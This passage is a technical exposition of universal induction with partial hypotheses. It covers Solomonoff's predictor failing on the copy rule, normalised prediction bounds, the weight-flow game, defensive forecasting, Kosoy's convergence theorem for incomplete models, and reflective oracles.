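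Some programs write x and then either halt or run forever without writing more. They count toward M(x) but not toward M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x) is always larger than M(x0) + M(x1). A function that can lose mass in this way is called a semimeasure. Suppose that M(x) = 0.010, M(x0) = 0.006 and M(x1) = 0.001. After x, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is the probability that the sequence ends there.

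A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p writes x, but it cannot determine how far the sum still is from M(x). Functions that a program can approximate from below are called lower semicomputable. M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it dominates all the others. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes M as a mixture in which a hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. If a k-bit program specifies the true source, the usual bounds for mixtures therefore hold with w = 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant. On a computable sequence, M's probabilities for the correct bits fall short of 1 by a total of at most k · ln 2 plus a constant.

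Hutter then asked about a sequence that follows the copy rule but is otherwise incomputable. He remarked that any child would soon predict the repeated bits, but that it was unknown "whether Solomonoff works or fails in this situation".

The guarantee for computable sources doesn't apply here, because no program generates the sequence. M's class includes the copy rule with a fair coin for the free bits, so after n pairs M(x) is at least a constant times 2⁻ⁿ. But other programs may predict the free bits better and the copies worse, as H2 did in the example with all zeros. M(x) can then be far larger than this minimum, so the minimum doesn't show that M predicts the copies well. A sleeping specialist avoids the problem by adopting the learner's forecasts, but it isn't clear that the copy rule can do the same. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's forecasts from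 below, so a rule completed with those forecasts may not belong to the class that M dominates.

The same question arises in classification. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of a learner that sees images of characters, each followed by the character's code. A fairly simple rule probably connects each image to its code, but there is no reason to expect a simple, or even computable, distribution to generate the images. If M could learn only sequences that are computable as a whole, there would be no guarantee that it would learn to predict the codes.

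### A sequence on which M fails

Lattimore and colleagues proved that M can fail on the copy rule. They first construct, for any number n, a string z after which M gives almost all its probability to the sequence ending:

1. Start with z as the empty string, and compute better and better approximations of M from below.
2. As soon as the approximation for z0 or z1 rises above 2⁻ⁿ, add the opposite bit to z.
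3. Repeat step 2 with the longer z for as long as it applies.

Each extension leaves more than 2⁻ⁿ of mass on the branch not taken. The total mass is at most 1, so z stops growing after fewer than 2ⁿ steps. From then on, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2⁻ⁿ.

M(z) is much larger, because a short program can carry out these steps and write z. The only number it needs is n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to encode, so M(z) is at least a constant times 1/n². For n = 20, leaving constants aside, M(z) is at least 1/400, while M(z0) and M(z1) together are at most 1/524,288. M therefore assigns a probability of less than 0.001 to any next bit following z. This is partly because the program that writes z then waits forever for an approximation to pass the threshold and never writes another bit.

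They then join such strings into one infinite sequence, making n grow fast enough to outweigh the effect of all the earlier strings. Along this sequence, the combined probability of 0 and 1 comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. They then double every bit, so that the sequence obeys the copy rule. For every program that writes the original sequence up to its nth bit and then stops, there is another, a constant number of bits longer, that writes the doubled sequence up to the first copy of that bit and then stops. So infinitely often, just before the second copy, at least a fixed fraction of M's mass belongs to programs that will write nothing more. M's probability for the copy is then below 1 by at least a fixed margin, even though the sequence has always obeyed the rule.

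The missing probability goes to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues add that M's probability for the correct copy stays above some positive constant. Their positive theorem implies that someone who predicts whichever bit M gives the higher probability will eventually get every copy right.

### Why the normalised predictor succeeds

Solomonoff himself preferred a version of M that divides out the lost mass:

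M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In the numerical example above, normalisation gives 0 a probability of 0.006/0.007, or about 0.86, instead of 0.6. Most researchers used the unnormalised M because it is convenient and the choice seldom affects a result.

Universal induction can learn to predict the bits that a rule fixes, even when the rule leaves other bits open. Lattimore and colleagues prove this for rules that are programs which, given any finite string, either predict the next bit or abstain. If such a rule makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and never errs, M_norm's probability for the predicted bit tends to 1. The bits on which the rule abstains can be anything.

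Suppose the rule correctly predicts the bit b after the history x, and call the other bit b′. The proof shows that M(xb′) becomes negligible compared with M(xb).

The proof starts by collecting all programs whose output breaks the rule somewhere and cutting off each output at the first broken prediction. Each of these programs then writes one finite string and nothing more, however many further coin flips it reads, so it behaves like a program that writes a string and halts. Let m(y) be the probability that a universal machine for halting programs outputs exactly y. Every program that writes xb′ is in the collection, so M(xb′) is at most a constant times m(xb′). Swapping the last bit of a string takes a fixed number of extra program bits, so m(xb′) is at most a constant times m(xb).

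The last step compares m(xb) with M(xb). A program that writes exactly a million zeros and halts must encode the number one million, whereas a program that writes zeros forever is short and counts toward M for every length. The ratio m/M therefore goes to zero as the string of zeros gets longer. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that the same happens along every infinite sequence. Therefore, M(xb′)/M(xb) goes to zero and M_norm(b | x) goes to 1.

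Their result is about the prefixes of a single sequence and does not hold for all long strings. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, point out that the ratio doesn't go to zero for strings made of zeros followed by a single 1, but no infinite sequence begins with more than one of these strings.

The proof also requires the rule to give an answer on every string, even if the answer is to abstain. Otherwise no program could reliably find the first wrong prediction. Lattimore and colleagues relax this slightly by requiring answers only along the actual sequence. This covers, for example, a sequence of programs that all produce output, with each program followed by the first bit of its output. They suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever. One such rule goes through a list of all programs, predicts a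 1 for each that halts, and never answers for the rest.

Sterkenburg has reservations about normalisation because programs can approximate M_norm only in the limit, not from below, so there is no assurance that each approximation is better than the last. He asks why someone who accepts this wouldn't just use a plain mixture over all distributions that programs can compute in the limit. Lattimore and colleagues point out that M's forecasts are no easier to compute than M_norm's. Normalising also makes sense when another bit is certain to come, since it amounts to conditioning on the sequence not ending there.

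### How fast the errors shrink

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) note in their October preprint, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, that the proof of the positive theorem relies on a private communication, the 2010 note by Lempp and colleagues, and that they could find no public version. They give this as the reason nobody had derived a rate of convergence. Andreev and Kumok, however, thank Miller for a copy of the note and restate its result.

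Bauwens and Kuznetsov also qualify the negative theorem. Lattimore and colleagues define M through a universal machine and state that their results hold for any such machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow M to be any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. The ratio between two such functions can vary from string to string within fixed bounds, which is enough to change how much mass is lost after a given history. They think the failure occurs for some of these functions but not all, though they give no proof. Their own bounds are for the normalised forecasts and hold for every such M.

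Let k be the length in bits of a program that checks whether a string obeys the rule, and let the error at a fixed bit be the normalised probability of the wrong value. For any power g above 1, they prove that the errors raised to the power g, summed over all the bits that the rule fixes, total at most

O(k^(2g) · 2^(gk)).

The O stands for an unknown constant factor, which may depend on g. An infinite sum can be finite only if its terms go to zero, so this bound gives a new proof that the errors vanish, without using the 2010 note.

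The sum of the errors themselves (g = 1) can be infinite. If the error at the nth copy were 1/n, for instance, the squared errors would add up to about 1.64, but the sum of the errors would grow without limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the sum over the first N bits by O(k² · 2ᵏ · (log N)² · (log log N)²). They also prove that for some rules there are arbitrarily long strings on which the sum is at least a constant times log N/(log log N)², where N is the length of the string. Their proof uses the rule that every even bit is 0, and they note that the copy rule would also work. This lower bound rules out a suggestion by Lattimore and colleagues that the total might be at most proportional to the complexity of the rule. However, the bound grows extremely slowly. If the constant were 1, it would reach 10 only for strings of about 2¹⁰²⁴ bits.

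### The weight-flow game

These bounds come from a game that Andreev and Kumok invented to study the ratio m/M. Two players, here called Alice and Bob, move in turn on an infinite binary tree whose nodes are the finite strings. Alice places weights w(x) that total at most 1 on nodes. Bob sends one unit of flow down from the root, splits it between the two branches at each node, and may hold some back for later. Both can add to what they have placed but never remove any. Alice wins if the sum of (w(x)/B(x))^g along some path exceeds a target s, where B(x) is Bob's flow through x.

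Alice's weight w(x) represents the mass that M gives to the wrong bit after x. Her weights can only rise, because M is approximated from below. Bob's flow B(x) is also a semimeasure. If he has a computable strategy that keeps every path within the target, his flow is lower semicomputable, so M dominates it. Describing his strategy takes only slightly more bits than describing the rule, so M(x0) + M(x1) is at least about 2⁻ᵏ · B(x). The normalised error after x is then at most about 2ᵏ · w(x)/B(x), and raising this to the power g produces the factor 2^(gk).

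If Alice had to place all her weights at once, Bob could divide the flow at each node in proportion to the weight in each subtree, and the ratios along any path would add up to at most 1. When the players take turns, she can do better, as Andreev and Kumok show with a small example. Alice puts 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00, keeping 1/2 in reserve. Bob has three possible replies:

- He sends less than 1/2 to node 0. Both ratios then exceed 1/2, and their sum exceeds 1.
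- He sends more than 1/2 to node 0. Alice puts her reserve on node 1, where he can now send less than 1/2, so the ratio there exceeds 1.
- He sends exactly 1/2 to node 0, and has to pass all of it on to node 00 to keep that path from exceeding 1. Alice puts her reserve on node 01. Bob can still send his other 1/2 there, which raises the flow through node 0 to 1, and the ratios on this path are 1/4 and 1, or 1.25 in total.

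The threat of Alice using her reserve stops Bob from sending too much flow to the left early on. By repeating this threat in subtrees, she can reach any total. Bauwens and Kuznetsov calculate how deep the tree must be. Once Alice can reach a total of s, each further round adds only about 2^(−4s), so the depth grows exponentially with the total. The lower bound on M's errors therefore grows only about as fast as log N.

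Bob's defence shows why the squared errors have a finite total. For each level i = 1, 2, 3, …, he watches for i(i+1) · 2ⁱ nodes on one path whose ratios all exceed 2⁻ⁱ. When he finds them, he sends just enough extra flow down the path to bring one of these ratios back to 2⁻ⁱ. If the extra flow is δ, the part of Alice's weight that exceeds 2⁻ⁱ · B falls by δ/2ⁱ at each of these nodes, or by i(i+1) · δ in total. Her weights add up to at most 1, so Bob uses at most 1/(i(i+1)) extra flow at level i. These bounds add up to 1 over all levels, so he never runs out of flow.

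Each path then has fewer than i(i+1) · 2ⁱ nodes with a ratio between 2⁻ⁱ and 2 · 2⁻ⁱ. With g = 2, these nodes contribute at most 4i(i+1)/2ⁱ to the sum, and these bounds add up to 32 over all levels. With g = 1, the bound for level i is 2i(i+1), which grows with i, so the argument gives no finite bound on the total. Up to three nodes on a path may have ratios above 1, and Bob handles these by mixing in some flow that follows Alice's weights.

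### Classifying films

Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour films in video files. The classifier should be easy to learn, but any realistic distribution over films would be very complex, and they remark that it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean. Solomonoff's guarantee for computable sources depends on the complexity of the films and the classifier together, while a bound for partial rules depends only on the complexity of the classifier.

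The general bound for partial rules still grows exponentially in k. They prove a much smaller one for classifiers that label each input with one bit and finish within a fixed computable time limit. For any inputs, the errors on the labels, raised to a power g above 1, add up to at most

O(k^(1+g) · (log k)^(2g)).

With g = 2 and the constants left out, the two expressions grow as follows.

| Program length k | Any computable rule, k⁴ · 2^(2k) | Time-bounded classifier, k³ · (log₂ k)⁴ |
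|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁵ |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁶ |
| 40 | 3.1 × 10³⁰ | 5.1 × 10⁷ |

The entries show only how each bound grows with k. Doubling k from 20 to 40 multiplies the general bound by about 18 trillion and the bound for classifiers by about 18. The entries don't estimate actual errors, because nobody knows the constants, and the constant for classifiers depends on the time limit.

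The improvement comes from treating all the candidate classifiers together. There are about 2ᵏ programs of up to k bits, and playing a separate game for each would bring back the exponential factor. Bauwens and Kuznetsov instead adapt the halving algorithm, a standard online learning method that predicts the label given by most of the remaining candidates. Whenever the true classifier is in the minority, at least half of the candidates are eliminated, so this can happen at most about k times. They use this to divide the candidates' predictions into k groups, and Bob plays one game for each group. The time limit allows a program to list the candidates, since without it the program could not tell which of them ever produce a prediction. The argument also requires all candidates to make predictions at the same moments. Classifiers all predict right after each input, but two general rules may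 fix different bits.

M's total error on the labels can grow without limit even for classifiers, including the classifier that labels every input 0. A different universal predictor avoids this by taking each input as given and assigning probabilities only to the labels, as in a definition that Alexey Chernov, Alexander Shen and colleagues introduced in 2008. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that, whatever the inputs are, this predictor's errors on the labels add up to at most k · ln 2 plus a constant, which is the same bound M has on a fully computable sequence. So M's total error on the labels grows without limit only because M has to predict the inputs too.

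### What remains open

Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound polynomial in k holds for all computable rules. The bound for classifiers carries over to outputs of a fixed length, but they cannot extend it to outputs of arbitrary length.

The 2011 proof does not cover rules that give probabilities instead of certain predictions, such as a noisy copy rule under which each even bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The proof cuts off each program's output at the first broken prediction, but no single bit can break such a rule. Lattimore and colleagues expected these rules to need a different approach. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves convergence for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The question remains open there for the ordinary predictor.

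## Forecasts that converge to a set of distributions

A learner can score a noisy copy rule by its likelihood on the copied bits, because the rule gives each of those bits a definite probability. Many partial hypotheses don't give definite probabilities, so the learner has no single likelihood by which to multiply their weights. For example, the noisy sensor hypothesis requires only that each of three symbols always has probability at least 0.1. Depending on the member of the set, the probability of a given string of ten symbols can be as low as 0.1¹⁰ and, for some strings, as high as 0.8¹⁰ (about 0.11).

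A bettor can still use the hypothesis. Suppose every distribution in the set gives the symbol 0 a probability of at least 0.1, but a forecaster gives it 0.02 and sells, at that price, a ticket that pays 1 if the symbol is 0. A bettor who relies on the hypothesis should buy the ticket, even without knowing the probabilities of the other symbols. If the hypothesis is true, these purchases make money on average, and the forecaster can stop them only by raising its probability for 0 to at least 0.1.

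A specialist's weight changes like the capital of a bettor who spreads all of it over the possible symbols in the proportions x(y) and buys tickets at the learner's prices q(y). When the symbol y occurs, both the weight and the capital are multiplied by x(y)/q(y). This bettor needs a probability for every symbol, but a bettor for a partial hypothesis needs only one bet that is favourable under every distribution in the set.

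### A forecast at which the bettor cannot gain

In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, showed how a forecaster of bits can avoid losing to a bettor who announces a strategy in advance. Each round has three steps:

1. The bettor announces a rule S(p), the number of tickets on 1 that it will buy if the forecast is p. A negative number means that it sells tickets.
2. The forecaster announces p.
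3. The bit y appears, and the bettor's capital changes by S(p) · (y − p).

If S is continuous, the forecaster can always choose p so that the bettor's capital does not rise, whichever bit appears. If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and the bettor trades no tickets. Otherwise S is positive everywhere or negative everywhere. If it is positive, the forecaster announces 1, and the bettor pays 1 for tickets that never pay more than 1. If it is negative, the forecaster announces 0, and the bettor gives tickets away. The argument assumes nothing about how y is generated, and y may even depend on p.

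This is useful because betting strategies can serve as statistical tests. If the bits really came from the forecast probabilities, a bettor who starts with 1 and never goes into debt would reach 1,000 with probability at most 1/1,000. Conversely, Jean Ville proved that for any event with probability below ε, some betting strategy multiplies its starting capital by more than 1/ε whenever the event happens. In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, Vovk (2007) traces the method to this game-theoretic view of probability, to work by Levin and Péter Gács on neutral measures, and to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's work on calibration.

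Forecasts are calibrated if about 30% of the bits are 1 in the rounds when the forecast is near 0.3, and likewise for every other value. Vovk and colleagues tested this property with a mixture of bettors, each betting only when the forecast is near one particular value. On 1,000 random bits, the resulting forecaster was almost indistinguishable from Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and rose after the second, pausing around 0.5. The example shows that correcting past errors can produce sensible forecasts, although it uses only one artificial sequence.

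The theorem fails if S can jump. Suppose a bettor buys one ticket when p is below 0.5 and sells one when p is 0.5 or more, and the environment emits a 1 exactly when p is below 0.5. The bettor then gains at least 0.5 in every round. If the bettor instead moves smoothly from buying to selling as p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, there is some p at which it neither buys nor sells, and the forecaster can announce that p. An observer who reads the forecasts with finite precision cannot use the jump. Vovk (2007) shows in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* that a forecaster can also handle rules with jumps if it can randomize its forecasts.

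### Two bettors and one price

Suppose bettor A relies on the hypothesis that the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6, and bettor B on the hypothesis that this probability is at most 0.5. With capital a, A buys a · (0.6 − p) tickets if p is below 0.6. With capital b, B sells b · (p − 0.5) tickets if p is above 0.5. Neither bets otherwise. The two sides balance when

a · (0.6 − p) = b · (p − 0.5), which gives p = (0.6a + 0.5b)/(a + b).

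If both start with 1, the forecast is 0.55, and A buys exactly the 0.05 tickets that B sells, so the forecaster neither gains nor loses. If the bit is 1, A gains 0.05 · 0.45 = 0.0225 from B, and if it is 0, A loses 0.05 · 0.55 = 0.0275 to B.

Suppose the bits are independent, with a true frequency of 0.7, so that A's hypothesis is true and B's is false. A's average gain in the first round is 0.05 · (0.7 − 0.55) = 0.0075. The table shows how the capital changes if it moves by the average amount in every round.

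| Rounds played | A's capital | B's capital | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 0.579 |
| 200 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 0.592 |
| 400 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.599 |

The forecast approaches 0.6, the edge of A's interval, and never gets near 0.7. Once the forecast is inside the interval, A has no reason to bet, and nobody else in this market believes the probability is higher. A third bettor who believed the probability was at least 0.68 would push the forecast up to 0.68.

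If the true frequency were 0.55, both hypotheses would be false and the forecast would tend to stay near 0.55. Whenever A became richer and pushed the price above 0.55, A would overpay and lose money to B.

### Kosoy's convergence theorem

Kosoy's forecasts cover the whole future, so her bettors need a market in more than the next bit. She adapted this market from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) treat such probabilities as market prices in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A share in the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price is the current probability. Each day a theorem prover settles more statements, and traders use strategies that depend continuously on the prices.

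A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem states that, for any theorem prover, there is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account, interprets these prices as a reasoner's beliefs. Many properties follow from the fact that no such trader can exploit the prices. For example, each price must converge, because a trader could otherwise make unlimited money by repeatedly buying low and selling high.

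Kosoy replaces the statements with sequences of observations, which may be random. After n observations, her forecaster gives a probability distribution over all infinite sequences that begin with them. A bettor can bet on any continuous function of the whole sequence, for example by buying a ticket that pays if the next twenty copies are all correct.

The theorem guarantees that, for any countable family of partial hypotheses, a single forecaster converges to every true one. If the source belongs to a hypothesis's set M, then with probability 1 the distance from the forecast to M tends to zero, after M is updated on the observations so far. Both the distance and the updating need careful definitions.

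In the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, the distance between two distributions is the most that the expected payoff of a bet can differ between them. The largest absolute value of the payoff f plus its steepest slope must be at most 1, so f cannot vary too sharply between similar sequences. Sequences are similar if they first differ far in the future. In Kosoy's version for the copy rule, two possible continuations are at distance 1 if they differ in the next symbol, 1/2 if they first differ in the one after it, then 1/4, and so on.

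Suppose a forecast assigns probability 0.9 to the next copy and otherwise follows the copy rule. The values of an allowed f can differ by at most 2/3 between sequences at distance 1, so the forecast is at distance 0.1 · 2/3 ≈ 0.067 from the rule's set. The same error about a copy ten symbols later gives a distance of about 0.0001.

The metric has to restart at each step, which Kosoy calls renormalising. If it always counted from the first observation, then after 1,000 observations all the remaining sequences would be within 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of one another, since they share those 1,000 symbols. Any two forecasts consistent with the past would then converge to each other, and the theorem would hold even for a forecaster that had learned nothing. Kosoy also allows other scales, which set how far ahead the forecasts must be reliable, and the forecaster depends on the scale chosen. On the scale above, the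 probability that the forecaster gives to the copy k pairs ahead tends to 1 for every fixed k.

**The updated set.** With a finite alphabet, the learner can condition each member of M that gave the history positive probability, and then add the boundary of the resulting set. This fails for continuous observations such as temperatures, because every exact history may have probability zero. Kosoy therefore uses what she calls a regular upper bound, which assigns a set Mₙ(y) to each history y of length n. It has to meet three conditions:

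- Each Mₙ(y) is convex.
- If some histories approach y, and distributions from their sets approach a limit, that limit belongs to Mₙ(y).
- For every member of M, the set contains that member's conditional distribution, except on histories to which the member gives total probability zero.

These conditions make the set large enough but allow it to be too large. For example, the set of all distributions consistent with the history meets them, but convergence to it is trivial.

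Even the smallest such set doesn't favour members that predicted the past well. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the observations are tosses of a coin with some fixed bias between 0.3 and 0.7. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a bias of 0.3 is still in the updated set, because it gave the history a positive probability. The forecaster can learn the bias only if the family includes narrower intervals as separate hypotheses. There are only countably many intervals with rational endpoints, so one forecaster can converge to all those that contain the true bias.

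### From favourable bets to convergence

The proof first finds a bet for each hypothesis. If a forecast μ lies at distance r > 0 from the convex set Mₙ(y), the Hahn-Banach theorem provides a flat boundary between them, and so a function f whose expected value is higher under every member of the set than under μ. The bettor buys f at the forecaster's price, which is the expectation of f under μ, so the gain on a sequence x is f(x) minus that expectation. The expected gain is zero under μ and positive under every member of the set.

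For the odd-symbol hypothesis, f can be a ticket that pays 1 if the next symbol is odd. If the forecast gives even symbols a probability of 0.2, the ticket costs 0.8 but is worth 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis, however it divides the probability between 1 and 3. Kosoy creates a separate bettor for each hypothesis and each tolerance ε. The bettor bets only when r is greater than ε, and its bets have size at most r − ε and an expected gain of at least ½ · (r − ε) · r. Like A's purchases near 0.6, the bets shrink smoothly to zero as r falls to ε, which keeps the betting rule continuous.

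The next step sets the prices so that the bettors as a group cannot profit on any sequence. The sum of their bets has a payoff β(μ, x), which depends on the forecast μ and the sequence x. A fixed-point theorem of the Kakutani type guarantees a forecast μ that gives all its probability to sequences on which β(μ, x) is as large as possible. The price of the combined bet then equals its maximum payoff. For a single bit this is the 2005 argument, in which the forecast is 1 if the bettors together want to buy tickets on 1, because 1 is then the best outcome for them. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Takemura extended that argument in 2004 from bits to any compact metric space of outcomes.

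One bettor could still profit without limit if another lost without limit, so Kosoy restricts the losses. She replaces each bettor with a mixture of copies that can lose at most 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the copy with limit b a weight of 1/b³. The mixture can lose at most Σ 1/b² = π²/6. She then numbers the bettors from 0 and gives number k a weight of 1/(k+1)², which limits their combined weighted losses to π⁴/36, or about 2.71. Since the weighted total never rises above zero, the mixture for bettor k can gain at most 2.71 · (k+1)². For k = 9, the limit is about 271.

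The last step uses the theory of martingales, which describes how a gambler's capital changes in a fair or favourable game. Suppose M is true. Each bet by one of its bettors then has an expected gain of at least ε/4 times the amount at stake. If these amounts added up to infinity, the expected gains would grow in proportion to their running total, while the random fluctuations would grow only about as fast as its square root. With probability 1, the profit would then grow without limit, but the prices keep it bounded. The amounts at stake therefore have a finite total, so the bets shrink to zero and in the limit the forecast is at most ε from the set. Kosoy includes bettors for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the distance tends to zero.

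Bets on distant events complicate this, because a bettor could accumulate many of them before any pays out. Kosoy's bettors therefore place a new bet only when the best and worst possible results of their earlier bets differ by at most 1. If the total at stake is finite, they can eventually bet in every round.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the forecasts approach every true hypothesis, but it gives no rate, so it doesn't bound the error after a million observations. It also gives no algorithm, because the proof only shows that suitable prices exist. *Forecasting using incomplete models* leaves computational complexity aside. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* compares the method with Bayesian updating, which is fast for a modest number of hypotheses with fast forecasts. Setting prices for a similar number of fast bettors seems intractable,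 because finding a fixed point is often as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class that includes finding Nash equilibria. The post adds that a fairly large class of bettors is easier to handle, and that it probably includes the bettors for partial hypotheses.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its announcement, *New paper*, that the approach lets an agent make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself. The theorem allows such environments, but it doesn't show that a bounded agent can make these predictions, because it doesn't provide a feasible algorithm.

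This convergence is also weaker than the merging of opinions, which holds in total variation and so covers all future events at once. Suppose a forecast gives each future copy a probability of 0.999 of being right, independently of the others. In Kosoy's renormalised metric, it is less than 0.001 away from the copy rule's set. Yet it gives a probability of only about 0.37 to the next 1,000 copies all being right, and zero to the rule holding forever, which has probability 1 under every member of the set. If later forecasts reduced the error per copy to 0.0001, then 0.00001, and so on, they would converge to the set in Kosoy's metric, but their distance from it in total variation would always be 1.

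Unlike the bound for specialists, Kosoy's theorem covers the odd symbol and the noisy sensor, and it extends beyond the next symbol. But specialists have a fast algorithm, and their bound holds even if their forecasts are wrong. Kosoy's theorem gives no guarantee for a false hypothesis, even a nearly true one, such as a hypothesis that the sensor gives 0 with probability 0.1 when the true probability is 0.099.

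### Guarantees defined by tests alone

Other researchers drop the assumption that any hypothesis is true and require only that the forecasts pass a chosen collection of tests. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced one such guarantee, outcome indistinguishability, in 2021. A test is a function f(x, p, y) of the available information x, the forecast p and the outcome y. The forecasts pass the test if f has nearly the same average over the real outcomes as over simulated outcomes drawn from the forecasts.

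Multicalibration, a closely related condition, requires the forecast errors to average out on each of many overlapping groups, including groups defined by the forecast itself. Formally, for every h in a chosen class, the sum of h(x, p) · (y − p) over all rounds must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Each term has the same form as a bettor's gain with S = h, so defensive forecasting applies.

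Such a guarantee is weak if its tests are easy to pass. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) considers the single test of whether the average forecast equals the average outcome. Its algorithm for this test first forecasts 0, then forecasts that each bit will equal the one before it. After T bits, the averages differ by at most 1/T. But if the bits alternate, starting with 1, every forecast is wrong.

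Guarantees designed for decisions can also leave forecasts inaccurate. Omniprediction requires one predictor to support decisions that compare well with those of a class of rival rules under many loss functions. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction (2026)* shows that a predictor can meet this requirement even if its forecasts are wrong on average. A stronger condition, loss outcome indistinguishability, tests the difference between a rival rule's loss and the loss from acting on the forecast. It is as strong as ordinary calibration combined with multiaccuracy, which requires forecast errors to be uncorrelated with every function in a class.

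Most of the early online work concerned yes-or-no outcomes. A 2025 survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, lists efficient and meaningful notions of calibration for more than two classes among the open questions. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an algorithm that works for multiclass, numerical and vector outcomes and handles infinite classes of tests. Even if an adversary chooses the data, its total error on a test over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, which is the best possible rate. The time for each forecast grows polynomially with the number of dimensions and logarithmically with the number of rounds so far.

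In general, finding a single forecast that balances all the tests is a fixed-point problem that can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing forecasts at random from a distribution that balances the tests on average. A method from 2025 finds such a distribution in polynomial time.

Their bound also gives a convergence rate for some partial hypotheses. For the odd-symbol hypothesis, the test can be whether the next symbol is odd. If every symbol is odd, the test's average value over the real outcomes is 1, so the forecasts must give odd symbols an average probability close to 1. With their constants, the average probability given to even symbols after T symbols is at most about 5.7/√T, which is below 0.006 after a million symbols.

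The test for the noisy sensor has to depend on the forecast. If the forecast gives 0 a probability p below 0.1, the test counts a 0 with weight equal to the shortfall, 0.1 − p. It counts nothing when p is at least 0.1. This is A's betting rule with a different threshold. If the sensor hypothesis is true, each shortfall adds at least its own square to the expected gap between real and simulated outcomes, so the average squared shortfall shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T.

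These rates apply only to averages over time and to forecasts of the next symbol. They allow large errors to recur forever at increasingly rare steps, whereas Kosoy's theorem implies that such errors eventually stop. Farina and Perdomo also point out that their guarantee does not bring the forecasts close to a true distribution in statistical distance, and that arbitrary data may have no true distribution.

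## A universal predictor that fills a rule's gaps with its own forecasts

A sleeping specialist keeps its weight because it adopts the learner's forecast. A universal predictor could also learn the copy rule this way if its class contained a hypothesis that follows the rule on the copied bits and agrees with the predictor on the free ones. The class used by Solomonoff's M is not guaranteed to contain such a hypothesis, because no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. Kusum's fellowship paper, dated August 2026 and mentored by Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, removes this obstacle by letting programs consult a reflective oracle. Chiang and Wyeth had already linked such a predictor to sleeping experts in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, where they argued that the ordinary universal distribution has only a weak version of the property. They later added that MIRI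 researchers had apparently known of the link, perhaps without publishing it.

### An oracle that may answer at random

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer on its own. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether a given program ever stops. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, note that Solomonoff's method needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on hypotheses that loop forever. But a halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it. The predictor does use it, so the predictor is still not one of its own hypotheses. Kusum adds that every oracle with fixed answers has this problem. A stronger oracle makes the old predictor's forecasts computable, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger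 class is again outside that class.

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano designed an oracle that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and use the same oracle. In the version Kusum uses, each question is whether a program T, given a history x, outputs 1 with probability greater than a fraction p. If T always halts, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

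Random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be wrong because the program does the opposite. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which makes 1 − r zero. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which makes it one. The only consistent value is r = 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle gives consistent answers about all programs at once.

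The oracle was designed for analyzing games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program ever finishes. With the oracle, each program can instead query which action has the higher expected payoff. The only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

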